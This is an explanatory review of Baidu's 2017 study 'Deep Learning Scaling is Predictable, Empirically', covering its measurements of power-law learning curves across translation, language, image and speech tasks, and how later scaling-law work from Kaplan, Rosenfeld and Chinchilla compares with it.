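# Hestness et al. 2017: Baidu's measurement of how deep learning error falls with more data

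## The question Baidu asked and how it measured the answer

In December 2017, nine researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a study of how the error of deep neural networks falls as their training data grows. It found that error follows a power law in the amount of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. How steeply error fell differed by task, and better network designs lowered the error without making it fall faster as data grew. Researchers now call such regularities "scaling laws", and Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review* for the research group Epoch AI, dates the modern study of them, "arguably", to this paper.

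A company that wants a better speech recognizer can look for a better network design, collect more recordings or buy more computing power. Hestness and colleagues thought the search for designs was hard to plan around because it often depends on what they called "unreliable epiphany". Data and computation are easier to plan for if the company can predict how much accuracy a given amount will add. In 2017 nobody could predict this with much confidence for a real application.

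### Learning curves and power laws

Generalization error is a model's error on examples it did not see in training. Researchers estimate it on a validation set, a batch of examples that they hold back for the purpose. A learning curve plots generalization error against the amount of training data. (Many engineers use the same phrase for a plot of error against training steps within a single run. On the curves in the Baidu paper every point is a different model at the end of its own training.)

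A power law here has the form error = a × m^b, where m is the number of training examples. The data exponent b is negative if error falls as data grows. If a = 4 and b = −0.5, the error is 0.4 with 100 examples, 0.2 with 400, 0.1 with 1,600 and 0.05 with 6,400, so each quadrupling of the data halves the error. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log(a) + b × log(m), so the four points lie on a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. Changing a from 4 to 2 halves every error and moves the line down without tilting it, which is why a is called the offset.

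The exponent determines how much more data someone must buy to reduce the error. Halving the error takes four times as much data at an exponent of −0.5, but 1,024 times as much (2^10) at −0.1.

Learning curves don't have to take this shape, so Baidu had to check for the straight line in each field. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the evidence and found many curves that follow a power law or an exponential, some on which performance gets worse with more data, and no universal form.

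### What theory predicted

Theorists had expected steep power laws. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, worked out how an idealized learning machine's error should fall as the number of training examples, m, grows large. If the training labels contain no mistakes and exactly one setting of the machine's parameters is correct, error falls as m^−1. If a whole region of settings is correct, it falls as m^−2. If the labels are noisy and the machine is deterministic, error falls only as m^−0.5. If the labels are noisy and the machine's answers are also partly random, error approaches a constant plus a term in m^−1. The constant is irreducible error, which no amount of data removes.

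Other theorists proved upper bounds on error, many using the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a model can label in every possible way. These bounds are also power laws under certain assumptions, such as having far more training examples than the model has the capacity to fit. Hestness and colleagues judged that such assumptions are too strict for real applications, and that the bounds are therefore loose or even uninformative.

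The exponent −0.5 is easiest to understand with a coin-flipping example, which Hestness and colleagues derive in an appendix. The learner's only task is to estimate the probability that a fair coin lands heads. It sees i flips and uses the fraction of heads as its estimate. Its error is the distance between that estimate and the true probability, 0.5.

To find the expected error, one averages over all 2^i possible sequences of flips, which are equally likely. Sequences with the same number of heads, k, give the same error, and there are C(i, k) of them (the number of ways to choose k flips out of i). Hence:

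expected error = (1 / 2^i) × the sum over k of C(i, k) × |k/i − 1/2|

With two flips, one of the four possible sequences has no heads and one has two heads. The estimates from those two sequences are off by 0.5 and the other two are exactly right, so the average error is 0.25. With four flips it is 0.1875. For any even number of flips i, the average error is C(i, i/2) / 2^(i+1), which is roughly 1/√(2πi) by Stirling's approximation for factorials. That is about 0.04 after 100 flips and 0.02 after 400, so the error halves when the amount of data quadruples.

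Hutter (2021) observed in *Learning Curve Theory* that the result for coins extends, by the central limit theorem, to virtually any model with a finite number of parameters and more data than parameters. The same argument explains the other commonly predicted exponent, −1. The exponent is −0.5 when the score is the absolute size of the miss. If the score instead behaves like the square of the miss when the miss is small, as logarithmic loss does, the exponent becomes −1, because the square of 1/√i is 1/i.

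But no model of this kind yields the shallower exponents, between −0.07 and −0.35, that the Baidu group later measured. Hutter conjectured that explaining them requires data of unbounded complexity, where there is always something left to learn. He illustrated the idea with a learner that only memorizes, so it is right about any item it has seen before and wrong about every new one. If the frequency of the n-th most common item falls as n^−(1+α), which is close to the pattern of words in a text, the learner's error falls with exponent −α/(1+α). For α = 0.1, that is about −0.09. Real networks do more than memorize, but the example suggests why error might fall slowly on data such as language, which has a very long tail of rare facts to learn.

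### What others had measured

Several groups had already plotted performance against the amount of training data. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill at Microsoft measured how accurately programs choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". They wanted a better grammar checker and had to decide whether to work on algorithms or on data. No one had to label the examples, since well-edited text already contains the right word. They trained four simple learning algorithms on up to one billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem, and averaged accuracy over ten sets of confusable words. Accuracy was still rising at one billion words. For "among" and "between", it rose from 82% with one million words to 90% with one billion. They described the curves as "log-linear", meaning that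 each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of percentage points.

Baidu had already measured how error falls with more data in speech recognition. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples drawn from 12,000 hours of English recordings. The network got 29.23% of words wrong with 120 hours, 13.80% with 1,200 and 8.46% with all 12,000. The paper called this a power law, with error falling by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. But the error fell by 53% over the first tenfold increase and by 39% over the second, which departs slightly from a power law. The fixed-size network may have been running short of capacity, or there may have been an irreducible error, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

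Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used a Google collection of 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of which were wrong. They trained a network on 10, 30, 100 or 300 million images, then adapted it to other tasks, and concluded that performance "increases logarithmically" with data. Hestness and colleagues call this result curious and cite it as a finding about image classification, but the tests that varied the amount of data measured object detection and segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object), after further training on a different data set. Sun and colleagues also warned that they had chosen their training settings from experience with about one million images, and that their figures therefore understate the value of data. They had little room to tune those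 settings because four passes through the full collection took two months on 50 processors.

Anyone extrapolating a learning curve has to know whether it is logarithmic or a power law. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. Across a thirtyfold increase in data, a power law with exponent −0.1 and a logarithmic decline between the same two endpoints differ by less than 2%. Over a long enough range, however, a logarithmic curve, in which accuracy gains a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in data, predicts accuracy above 100%, while a power law predicts error that approaches a lower limit without crossing it.

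Even together, these studies could not settle the question, because each covered only one field and they differed in how they measured performance and treated model size. A steeper curve in speech than in text might have reflected a difference between the tasks, or only a difference between two research groups' methods. Nobody had applied one method across several fields.

### The procedure

In each field, Hestness and colleagues started with a network design that held, or had recently held, the best published result on a data set large enough that a model could still learn something useful from a hundredth or a thousandth of it. They first reproduced the published result. Then they shuffled the data, so that any part would resemble the whole, and cut it into subsets that roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on) over two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every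 model in a field on the same validation set, which did not overlap with any of the subsets.

Hestness et al. cut off sequences after 150 characters when training their character-level language models, and did not count the text beyond that point towards the size of the training set.

The group then removed regularization, the techniques that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. A common one is weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero. These techniques reduce a network's effective capacity, and the group wanted to see how much capacity each amount of data requires. Without regularization, they could look for the smallest network able to overfit a given subset.

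The team then trained many versions of the network on the smallest subset, varying the number of layers and their width, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss as the best-fit model for that amount of data. For the next subset, they estimated the best model size by scaling up the previous one, often in proportion to the data or somewhat more slowly. They trained candidates near that size and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples the network processes between updates), and sometimes they repeated runs with different random seeds. The learning curve joins the results of the best-fit models, one for each subset.

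The table lists what went into each curve. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks read a sequence one element at a time. ResNets are image networks with shortcuts between layers. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Field | Training data | Networks | Error reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Up to 4.5 million sentences | LSTM with attention | Share of wrong tokens (words or word pieces) |
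| Language modelling, words | 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word data set | LSTM, recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy loss |
| Language modelling, characters | 0.01% to 4% of the same set | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy loss |
| Image classification | 1 to 800 ImageNet pictures for each of 1,000 classes | ResNet | Share of wrong labels; cross-entropy loss |
| Speech recognition | Up to 11,940 hours of English | Deep Speech 2, attention model | Share of wrong characters |

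The group did not follow its own rules everywhere. Its reported translation results come from networks trained with dropout, a form of regularization that switches off a random part of the network (here 20%) at each training step. Runs without dropout gave similar exponents, so this probably matters little. In image classification the group kept data augmentation, so it also trained on copies of the pictures that were flipped or had altered brightness, contrast and colour. This exception is harder to dismiss, because altered copies act somewhat like extra data. If they help more when pictures are scarce, they would make the curve shallower than it would be without them. The group reported no comparison that would show how large this effect is.

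A smaller concern is that in most of the fields, the group used the same validation set to pick the best-fit model and to report its error. Picking the best of many candidates this way tends to make the reported error slightly too low. A large validation set keeps this bias small, and the group asked for one large enough to estimate the error with little variance.

The experiments took roughly 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks. That is equivalent to 600 chips running for a month. The longest single runs lasted six weeks, and the group often ran out of memory when training on the largest subsets.

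Baidu's method isolates the effect of data better than earlier studies did. The learning curve of a fixed-size network eventually flattens because the network runs out of capacity, whatever the data. Baidu let model size grow, so each point on its curves approximates the best result a given architecture can achieve with a given amount of data, though a more thorough search might find a better model.

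The subsets were also random samples from one source, so "more data" means more data of the same kind. Amodei and colleagues had suspected that for speech, the variety of speakers, microphones and surroundings matters as much as the number of hours recorded, but this procedure doesn't test that.

The curve also does not hold computation fixed. The group trained each candidate model for as long as necessary, and because model size grows with data along the curve, the computation needed for each point rises faster than the amount of data. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget has to trade a larger model against more examples, and a curve of best-fit models does not directly show how to make that trade. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied that problem in 2020.

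## What the error curves showed and whether the slope is fixed

Hestness and colleagues found that the error curve had a straight section on logarithmic axes in every field they tested. Nearly all the slopes were shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that theorists had predicted, and they differed considerably between fields.

| Task | Model | Data range | Error measure | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
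|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Word models | LSTM | 0.1% to 40% of Billion Word | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Word models | Recurrent highway network | Same | Cross-entropy | −0.070 | 20,000 times |
| Character models | Recurrent highway network | 0.01% to 4% of Billion Word | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
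| Images | ResNet | 1 to 800 pictures per class | Top-1 error | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Images | ResNet | Same | Top-5 error | −0.488 | 4 times |
| Images | ResNet | Same | Cross-entropy | −0.350 | 7 times |
| Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Up to 11,940 hours | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Speech | Attention model | Same | Wrong characters | −0.296 | 10 times |

Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which its first five guesses are all wrong. The last column is calculated from the exponent b. If the line continues, halving the error takes 2^(1/|b|) times the data. Doubling the data removes about 19% of the errors in speech recognition but only 4.5% of a word model's loss. A company with 1,000 hours of recordings would need about 10,000 to halve its error, and might well find them. A company that had used up the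 Billion Word data set would need about 36 trillion words to halve its loss, and even that might not work, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly.

Exponents for different error measures are not directly comparable. The same ResNets on the same images gave three different exponents under three error measures, so the difference between translation (−0.128) and speech (−0.299) might partly reflect how each was scored. The difference between image classification and word-level language modeling is safer to interpret, because it remains when both use cross-entropy (−0.350 and −0.066).

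### Why fixed-size models level off

For translation, the group also trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every subset of the data. A power law plus a constant, error = a × m^b + c, fitted both curves to within 0.6%, with exponents of −0.360 for the smaller network and −0.300 for the larger. The constant c is the error that remains when a network runs out of capacity.

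The curve through the best-fit models is more useful because it has a longer straight stretch, though its slope is shallower, with an exponent of −0.128. The steeper exponent, −0.360, describes only the part of the error above the smaller network's floor. Doubling the data removes 22% of that part and none of the floor. The formula for the best-fit curve has no constant, so −0.128 describes how the whole error falls with more data as larger networks replace smaller ones.

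The same thing happened in speech recognition. A version of Deep Speech 2 with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. A version with 87 million parameters stayed close to the best-fit curve for much longer.

### Where the straight line begins and ends

Hestness and colleagues divided a typical learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has very little data and does no better than guessing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing gives a top-1 error of 99.9% and a cross-entropy loss of about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). Baidu's ResNets stayed near those values until they had roughly 25 pictures per class. The image exponents are therefore based on a 32-fold range of data, from about 25 to 800 pictures per class, although the whole experiment covered an 800-fold range.

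The power-law region comes next. After it, the curve should flatten as it approaches irreducible error, which can come from wrong labels, for example. The group saw this last region only on toy problems.

The largest runs, however, drifted above the line, starting at 10% of the Billion Word data set for word models and 2% for character models. The group attributed this to large networks being harder to train and some having run out of capacity. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, which supports this explanation. But the group treated the drift as a cue to search harder for good settings, and if researchers search harder only when a result misses the line, the line will look straighter than if they had searched equally hard for every result. Even after tuning, the word models ended up at or just above the line, and a curve that was starting to flatten would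 look much the same.

### Does a better design change the slope?

The Baidu paper's boldest claim is that better architectures and optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training) lower the error curve without making it steeper. The conclusion states this without qualification, but an earlier passage says only that architecture improvements "might not improve the power-law exponent".

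If the claim is true, a better design lowers error as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor. In the character models, the Adam optimizer gave about 5% less error than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With a slope of −0.094, getting the same reduction from more data would take about 1.7 times as much, whether the data set is small or huge. Researchers could also save computing time by comparing designs on small data sets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

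The evidence came from a few comparisons. The character models had exponents of −0.0936 with SGD and −0.0954 with Adam. The two speech models, which have quite different encoders and decoders, had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. Among the word models, four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones but improved at the same rate.

The paper is inconsistent about whether LSTMs and recurrent highway networks have the same slope. The main text gives all the word models an exponent within 1% of −0.0656, but a table in the appendix gives −0.070 for the highway networks. Over the experiment's 400-fold range of data, the difference between −0.066 and −0.070 changes the loss by only 2.4%, which a little extra tuning could produce. But halving the loss would take 36,000 times as much data with the first exponent and 20,000 times as much with the second. An experiment of this size can rule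 out large differences in slope, but not small ones that would matter in a long extrapolation.

All of these comparisons were also between recurrent networks. The group tested only one kind of network each for translation and image classification, and it tested no transformers, which have since become the dominant design in language modelling. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier position in a text, whereas a recurrent network has to carry information forward step by step.

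Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared LSTMs with transformers by number of parameters rather than amount of data. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. The transformers' data exponent was −0.095 (reported without the minus sign). This is very close to the exponent for Baidu's character models, but the text and tokens were different, so I would not conclude much from the match.

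Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, ran the closest retest, on English-to-German translation with up to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared three networks of about 300 million parameters each: a standard transformer with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation, a transformer with a single stack of layers, and a hybrid with an LSTM decoder. They fitted loss = a × (1/D + C)^p, where D is the amount of data and C reflects the network's limited capacity. When data is the bottleneck, the loss falls as D^−p.

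One shared exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three designs well. By Bansal and colleagues' formula, the hybrid needs about 1.4 times as much data as the single-stack transformer to reach the same loss, as long as capacity is not the limit. The shared exponent is good support for Baidu's claim, but the hybrid was still half transformer, and a good fit does not rule out small differences between the designs' exponents. Bansal and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for very different architectures.

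They also said their exponent was in the same range as Baidu's. That is true of Baidu's fixed-size translation networks (−0.300 and −0.360) but not of the best-fit curve (−0.128). Baidu also measured token errors rather than loss.

The strongest evidence against a fixed slope comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters on web text and plotted loss against computation, after subtracting an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9. The exponent was −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers, so the transformer's advantage grew as the target loss fell. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

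Smaller changes behaved as Baidu had said they would. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements made to transformers since 2017, the exponent barely moved, from −0.093 to −0.089. Replacing Adam with SGD also made little difference.

These are compute exponents, though, and extra computation allows both more data and more parameters. A transformer might make better use of added parameters while learning from added data at the same rate as an LSTM, in which case Baidu's narrower claim would still hold. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap. Still, they cite a 2021 study in which Droppo and Elibol found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs in speech, one of the fields Baidu tested.

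Two comparisons listed in *Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggest that the slope can depend on architecture. In 2023, Tay and colleagues compared ten language-model architectures and found that their ranking changed with scale, so the best design on a small data set may not be the best at larger scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) studied models that predict the forces between atoms, some of which were built so that rotating a molecule always rotates the predicted forces with it. They found that the data exponent differed between architectures on the same data and task.

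Evidence on whether the optimizer changes the slope is mixed. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that a more sophisticated optimizer steepened the curve from an exponent of −0.12 to −0.31 as models grew. They tested this in a simplified regression problem and left open whether it holds for large language models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that different optimizers had almost the same exponent at large scale, between −0.029 and −0.030.

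Changing the data can change the slope in either direction. When Bansal and colleagues trained on sentence pairs whose English side was machine-translated from German, the exponent weakened from about −0.28 to −0.19. Filtering out bad sentence pairs or adding random errors hardly affected it. Hestness and colleagues had suggested that better data handling might beat the power law, and Sorscher and colleagues (2022) later showed that it can. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of that work, error can fall exponentially with data given a good enough measure of which examples to discard.

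### The missing constant

Baidu fitted its curves without a term for irreducible error, which can make a slope look much too shallow. For example, if a model's true loss is 2 + 2 × m^−0.2, with m measured in multiples of the smallest data set, the loss starts at 4 and falls to 2.80 with 100 times the data. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of −0.078, less than half the true exponent. At 10 times the data the line is only 2.5% too high, so the fit looks good. But at 10,000 times the data it predicts a loss of 1.95, which is below the irreducible loss of 2.

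Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) found a real case of this in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, when they trained an image transformer on up to 500 million examples. The results looked like a straight line, but curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40, each with its own irreducible error, fitted them almost equally well. An exponent of −0.24 fitted best, but −0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion examples. They argue that researchers should choose an exponent by how well it predicts larger runs left out of the fit.

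Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the constant for irreducible loss can understate exponents by more than a factor of two, and that a correct curve should bend on logarithmic axes. This matters most for Baidu's language models, because text has a lot of irreducible loss. The true exponent for word models could be considerably steeper than −0.066.

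Irreducible loss also weakens the evidence for parallel lines. It is the same for two optimizers that train on the same text, so Adam's 5% advantage in total loss has to shrink eventually. The lines can be parallel only over a limited range, such as the one Baidu measured.

### Why the exponents are small

Hutter's memorizing learner shows how a shallow slope can arise. After n examples, the learner has probably seen every item with a frequency above 1/n, so its error is roughly the combined frequency of all the rarer items. If the frequency of the k-th most common item falls as k^−(1+α), the unseen items begin at about rank n^(1/(1+α)). The combined frequency of all items beyond rank k is proportional to k^−α, and substituting n^(1/(1+α)) for k gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)).

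To reproduce Baidu's exponents, α would have to be about 0.07 for words (−0.066) and about 0.45 for images (−0.309). If the frequencies instead fall exponentially with rank, the exponent is −1. The slope in this model depends only on the data, which fits Baidu's claim. But the model has only one kind of learner, so it can't be used to test whether the architecture matters.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted data exponents for real text. They propose that more data lets a model use words from further back. The correlation between two tokens n apart falls as n^−β. Random noise in a sample of P tokens is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). With n tokens of usable context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by an amount that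 falls as n^−γ. Substituting the maximum detectable distance for n gives a loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured γ and β and predicted slopes of −0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories and −0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both agreed well with the learning curves of small transformers, with no parameters adjusted to fit those curves. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, so nobody knows yet whether the theory holds for the largest models.

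Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may share an exponent on a given data set and differ only in their offsets. They expect shallow networks to do worse, because the theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context it can detect. If so, Baidu's claim would hold only within a family of architectures. This might also explain the results for LSTMs, if LSTMs are poor at using distant words.

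Other theorists doubt that the slope comes from the data at all. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of points with no power laws in it, and the loss still followed a power law. When they moved from very simplified text to real text, the data exponent stayed near −0.5.

Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that current language models all share an exponent of about −1/3, and that it comes from the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. On this view, the data and the architecture affect only the offsets. They point to Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of language models, whose data exponent was −0.28 in the original analysis and −0.37 in a later one.

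Liu and Gore's argument does not transfer directly to Baidu's curves. They derive the exponent from the number of training steps. Their result applies to data because large language models see most of their text only once, so more data means more steps. Baidu trained each model on a fixed subset for as long as it kept improving, which is closer to the situation Cagnetta and colleagues describe.

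## Model size, compute and the path to Kaplan et al. 2020

Hestness and colleagues found that the parameter count of the best-fit model also follows a power law in the amount of data, growing more slowly than the data. For two-layer LSTMs that predict words, the model-size exponent was about 0.69, give or take 5%, so doubling the data increases the best-fit model's parameter count by about 61%.

| Best-fit model | Model-size exponent | Growth in parameters for ten times the data |
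|---|---|---|
| Word models, two-layer LSTM or recurrent highway network | 0.69 | 4.9 times |
| Word models, four-layer LSTM | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Character models trained with SGD | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Character models trained with Adam | 0.92 | 8.3 times |
| Images, ResNet | 0.573 | 3.7 times |

Theories of model capacity had led the group to expect exponents between 0.5 and 1, and all of the measured ones fall in that range. The group reported no exponent for translation, and it tried too few model sizes to get a meaningful one for speech.

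These exponents are probably less certain than the data exponents. Validation loss changes little with network size near the optimum, so slight noise can change which size appears best.

The character models trained with Adam had a 5% advantage in error over those trained with SGD, but they needed roughly 8 to 11 times as many parameters, so reaching the lower error would take much more computation.

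The computation needed for one pass through the data is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. Training a word model with 4.9 times the parameters on ten times the data therefore takes about 49 times as much computation per pass, and lowers the loss by 14%.

### One formula for data and model size

Baidu had one power law for error and another for model size, and neither gives the error of an arbitrary network on an arbitrary amount of data. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, proposed a single formula that does:

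error = a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number of parameters (in the earlier formulas m stood for examples), and c is the irreducible error. If the network's size is fixed, the error levels off at b × m^(−β) + c as data grows, as it did for Baidu's fixed-size networks. If the data is fixed and the network grows, the error levels off at a × n^(−α) + c. The group also adjusted the formula for very small networks and data sets, where a model can only guess.

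They tested the formula on six image data sets and three collections of text. For each, they trained networks of different widths on subsets of different sizes, changing the width by a fixed rule and keeping all other settings the same. To test extrapolation, they fitted the formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and at most an eighth of the data, then predicted the error of the larger runs. On ImageNet the predictions were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On WikiText-103, a set of about 100 million words, they were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, so the standard deviations better indicate how far off a single prediction might be.

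Rosenfeld and colleagues complained that Baidu had to search over models at large scale, "incurring prohibitive computational costs". Their own method needs no search, because the rule for widening the network determines every larger model in advance. However, a learning rate suited to a small network may not suit a large one, and they acknowledged that they had shown the method to work only with constant settings.

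Their formula also offers a way to interpret Baidu's model-size exponents. Enlarging the network stops being worthwhile once the model-size term, b × m^(−β), is much smaller than the data term, a × n^(−α). Setting the first term to a small fixed fraction of the second and solving for m gives a largest useful size that grows as n^(α/β). An exponent of 0.69 would then mean that error falls more steeply with parameters than with data.

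Hestness et al. also asked in their discussion which combination of model and data reaches a given error with the least computation. They minimized m × n while holding the error constant, and found that the best model size again grows as n^(α/β). This was a sketch of compute-optimal training, though they didn't test it by training a large model.

### What Kaplan and colleagues added

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements for transformers trained on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They reported that the loss follows a power law in model size, dataset size and compute, each holding when the other two are not the bottleneck.

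| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, not counting embeddings | 0.076 | 5.1% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6.4% |
| Computation, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 3.4% |

Embeddings are the parameters that turn each token and its position into numbers the network can process. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of their measure of model size because the trends looked much cleaner without them.

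Kaplan et al. also found that a transformer's shape matters little if its parameter count stays the same. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Researchers could therefore choose the number of parameters and worry less about how to arrange them, which removed much of the searching that Baidu had to do.

The law for data was tested over a narrower range than the laws for computation and model size. Kaplan and colleagues say their trends span eight orders of magnitude in computation and six in parameters, but only "over two" in data. That is no wider than the 400-fold range Baidu covered with its word models and again with its character models. The OpenAI runs used from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, but the joint formula for model size and data fitted poorly for the smallest dataset, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates.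 OpenAI also measured the data law with a single network shape of about 700 million parameters, whereas Baidu looked for the best model size for each amount of data. OpenAI did use far more text than Baidu, up to about 16 billion words.

Their joint formula for N parameters and D tokens differs from Rosenfeld's:

loss = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^(α_D)

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. Because the outer exponent applies to the whole sum, the benefit of more data depends on model size. The formula has no term for irreducible error, although Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually.

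They derived a rule for avoiding overfitting from this formula. A model's loss should stay within about 2% of what it would reach with unlimited data if the model trains on at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. A model with a billion parameters would need about 23 billion tokens, nearly all of WebText2.

Kaplan and colleagues then asked how best to use a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, so a budget of C operations limits the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens to about C/6. A larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27. With ten times the computation, a laboratory should make its model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. It should also stop training while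 the loss is still about 10% above where it would end up, because a larger model stopped early beats a smaller one trained to the end.

Kaplan et al. pointed out that this advice led to a contradiction. Their overfitting rule requires data to grow as about C^0.54, twice the exponent in the spending rule. At large enough compute, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that this might be the point where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text.

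### Ten times the model, how much more data?

Kaplan and colleagues noted that their results disagreed with Baidu's. They found that the dataset can grow more slowly than the model, while the Baidu study found that it has to grow faster.

Inverting Baidu's relation makes the two comparable. If parameters grow as data^0.69, data grows as parameters^(1/0.69), or parameters^1.45, so a model ten times larger goes with about 28 times as much data (10^1.45). The 5% margin on the exponent gives a range of 24 to 34 times, and Baidu's other exponents give between 12 times (characters with Adam) and 56 times (images).

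In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind gave a third answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated in three ways how best to split a compute budget between model size and data. First, they found the lowest loss that any of their training runs reached at each amount of computation. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, tried many model sizes within each, and estimated which size gave the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula with the same structure as Rosenfeld's, with separate terms for parameters and data plus a constant. All three methods implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, though the fitted formula favoured data somewhat more.

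They tested the result on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of training compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

| Source of the rule | What it answers | Data for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
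| Hestness and colleagues, word models | Which size does best on this much data? | 28 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, overfitting rule | How much data keeps overfitting small at this size? | 5.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, spending rule | Which split of this much computation gives the lowest loss? | 2.3 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Which split of this much computation gives the lowest loss? | 10 times |

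With Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected OpenAI's rule for allocating computation, a problem Baidu had not studied. They held the computation fixed and assumed a practically unlimited supply of fresh text, whereas Baidu held the data fixed. Chinchilla therefore doesn't prove that Baidu was right and OpenAI wrong, and its factor of 10 is nearer to OpenAI's 5.5 than to Baidu's 28.

In Rosenfeld's formula, however, the largest useful model and the most compute-efficient model both grow as n^(α/β) and differ only by a constant factor. If the formula were exactly right, asking a different question could not explain the gap between 28 and 10. Baidu also used recurrent networks, removed regularization from its language models and trained on a different kind of text, and any of these could have changed the exponent. The published experiments differ in all of these at once, so we can't tell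 from them which one matters.

### Why OpenAI's spending rule was off

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the discrepancy to the learning rate, which engineers usually lower gradually over a run. OpenAI had used one schedule for all its models. Partway through such a schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end at that point. This made short training runs look less effective than they were. Most of OpenAI's models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relation between computation and the best model size bends slightly at larger scales.

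Later researchers traced the gap to causes other than the learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected. According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), Pearce and Song attributed it in 2024 to how OpenAI counted parameters, while Porian and colleagues attributed it to how the last layer's computation was counted, the warm-up period at the start of training and the tuning of the optimizer.

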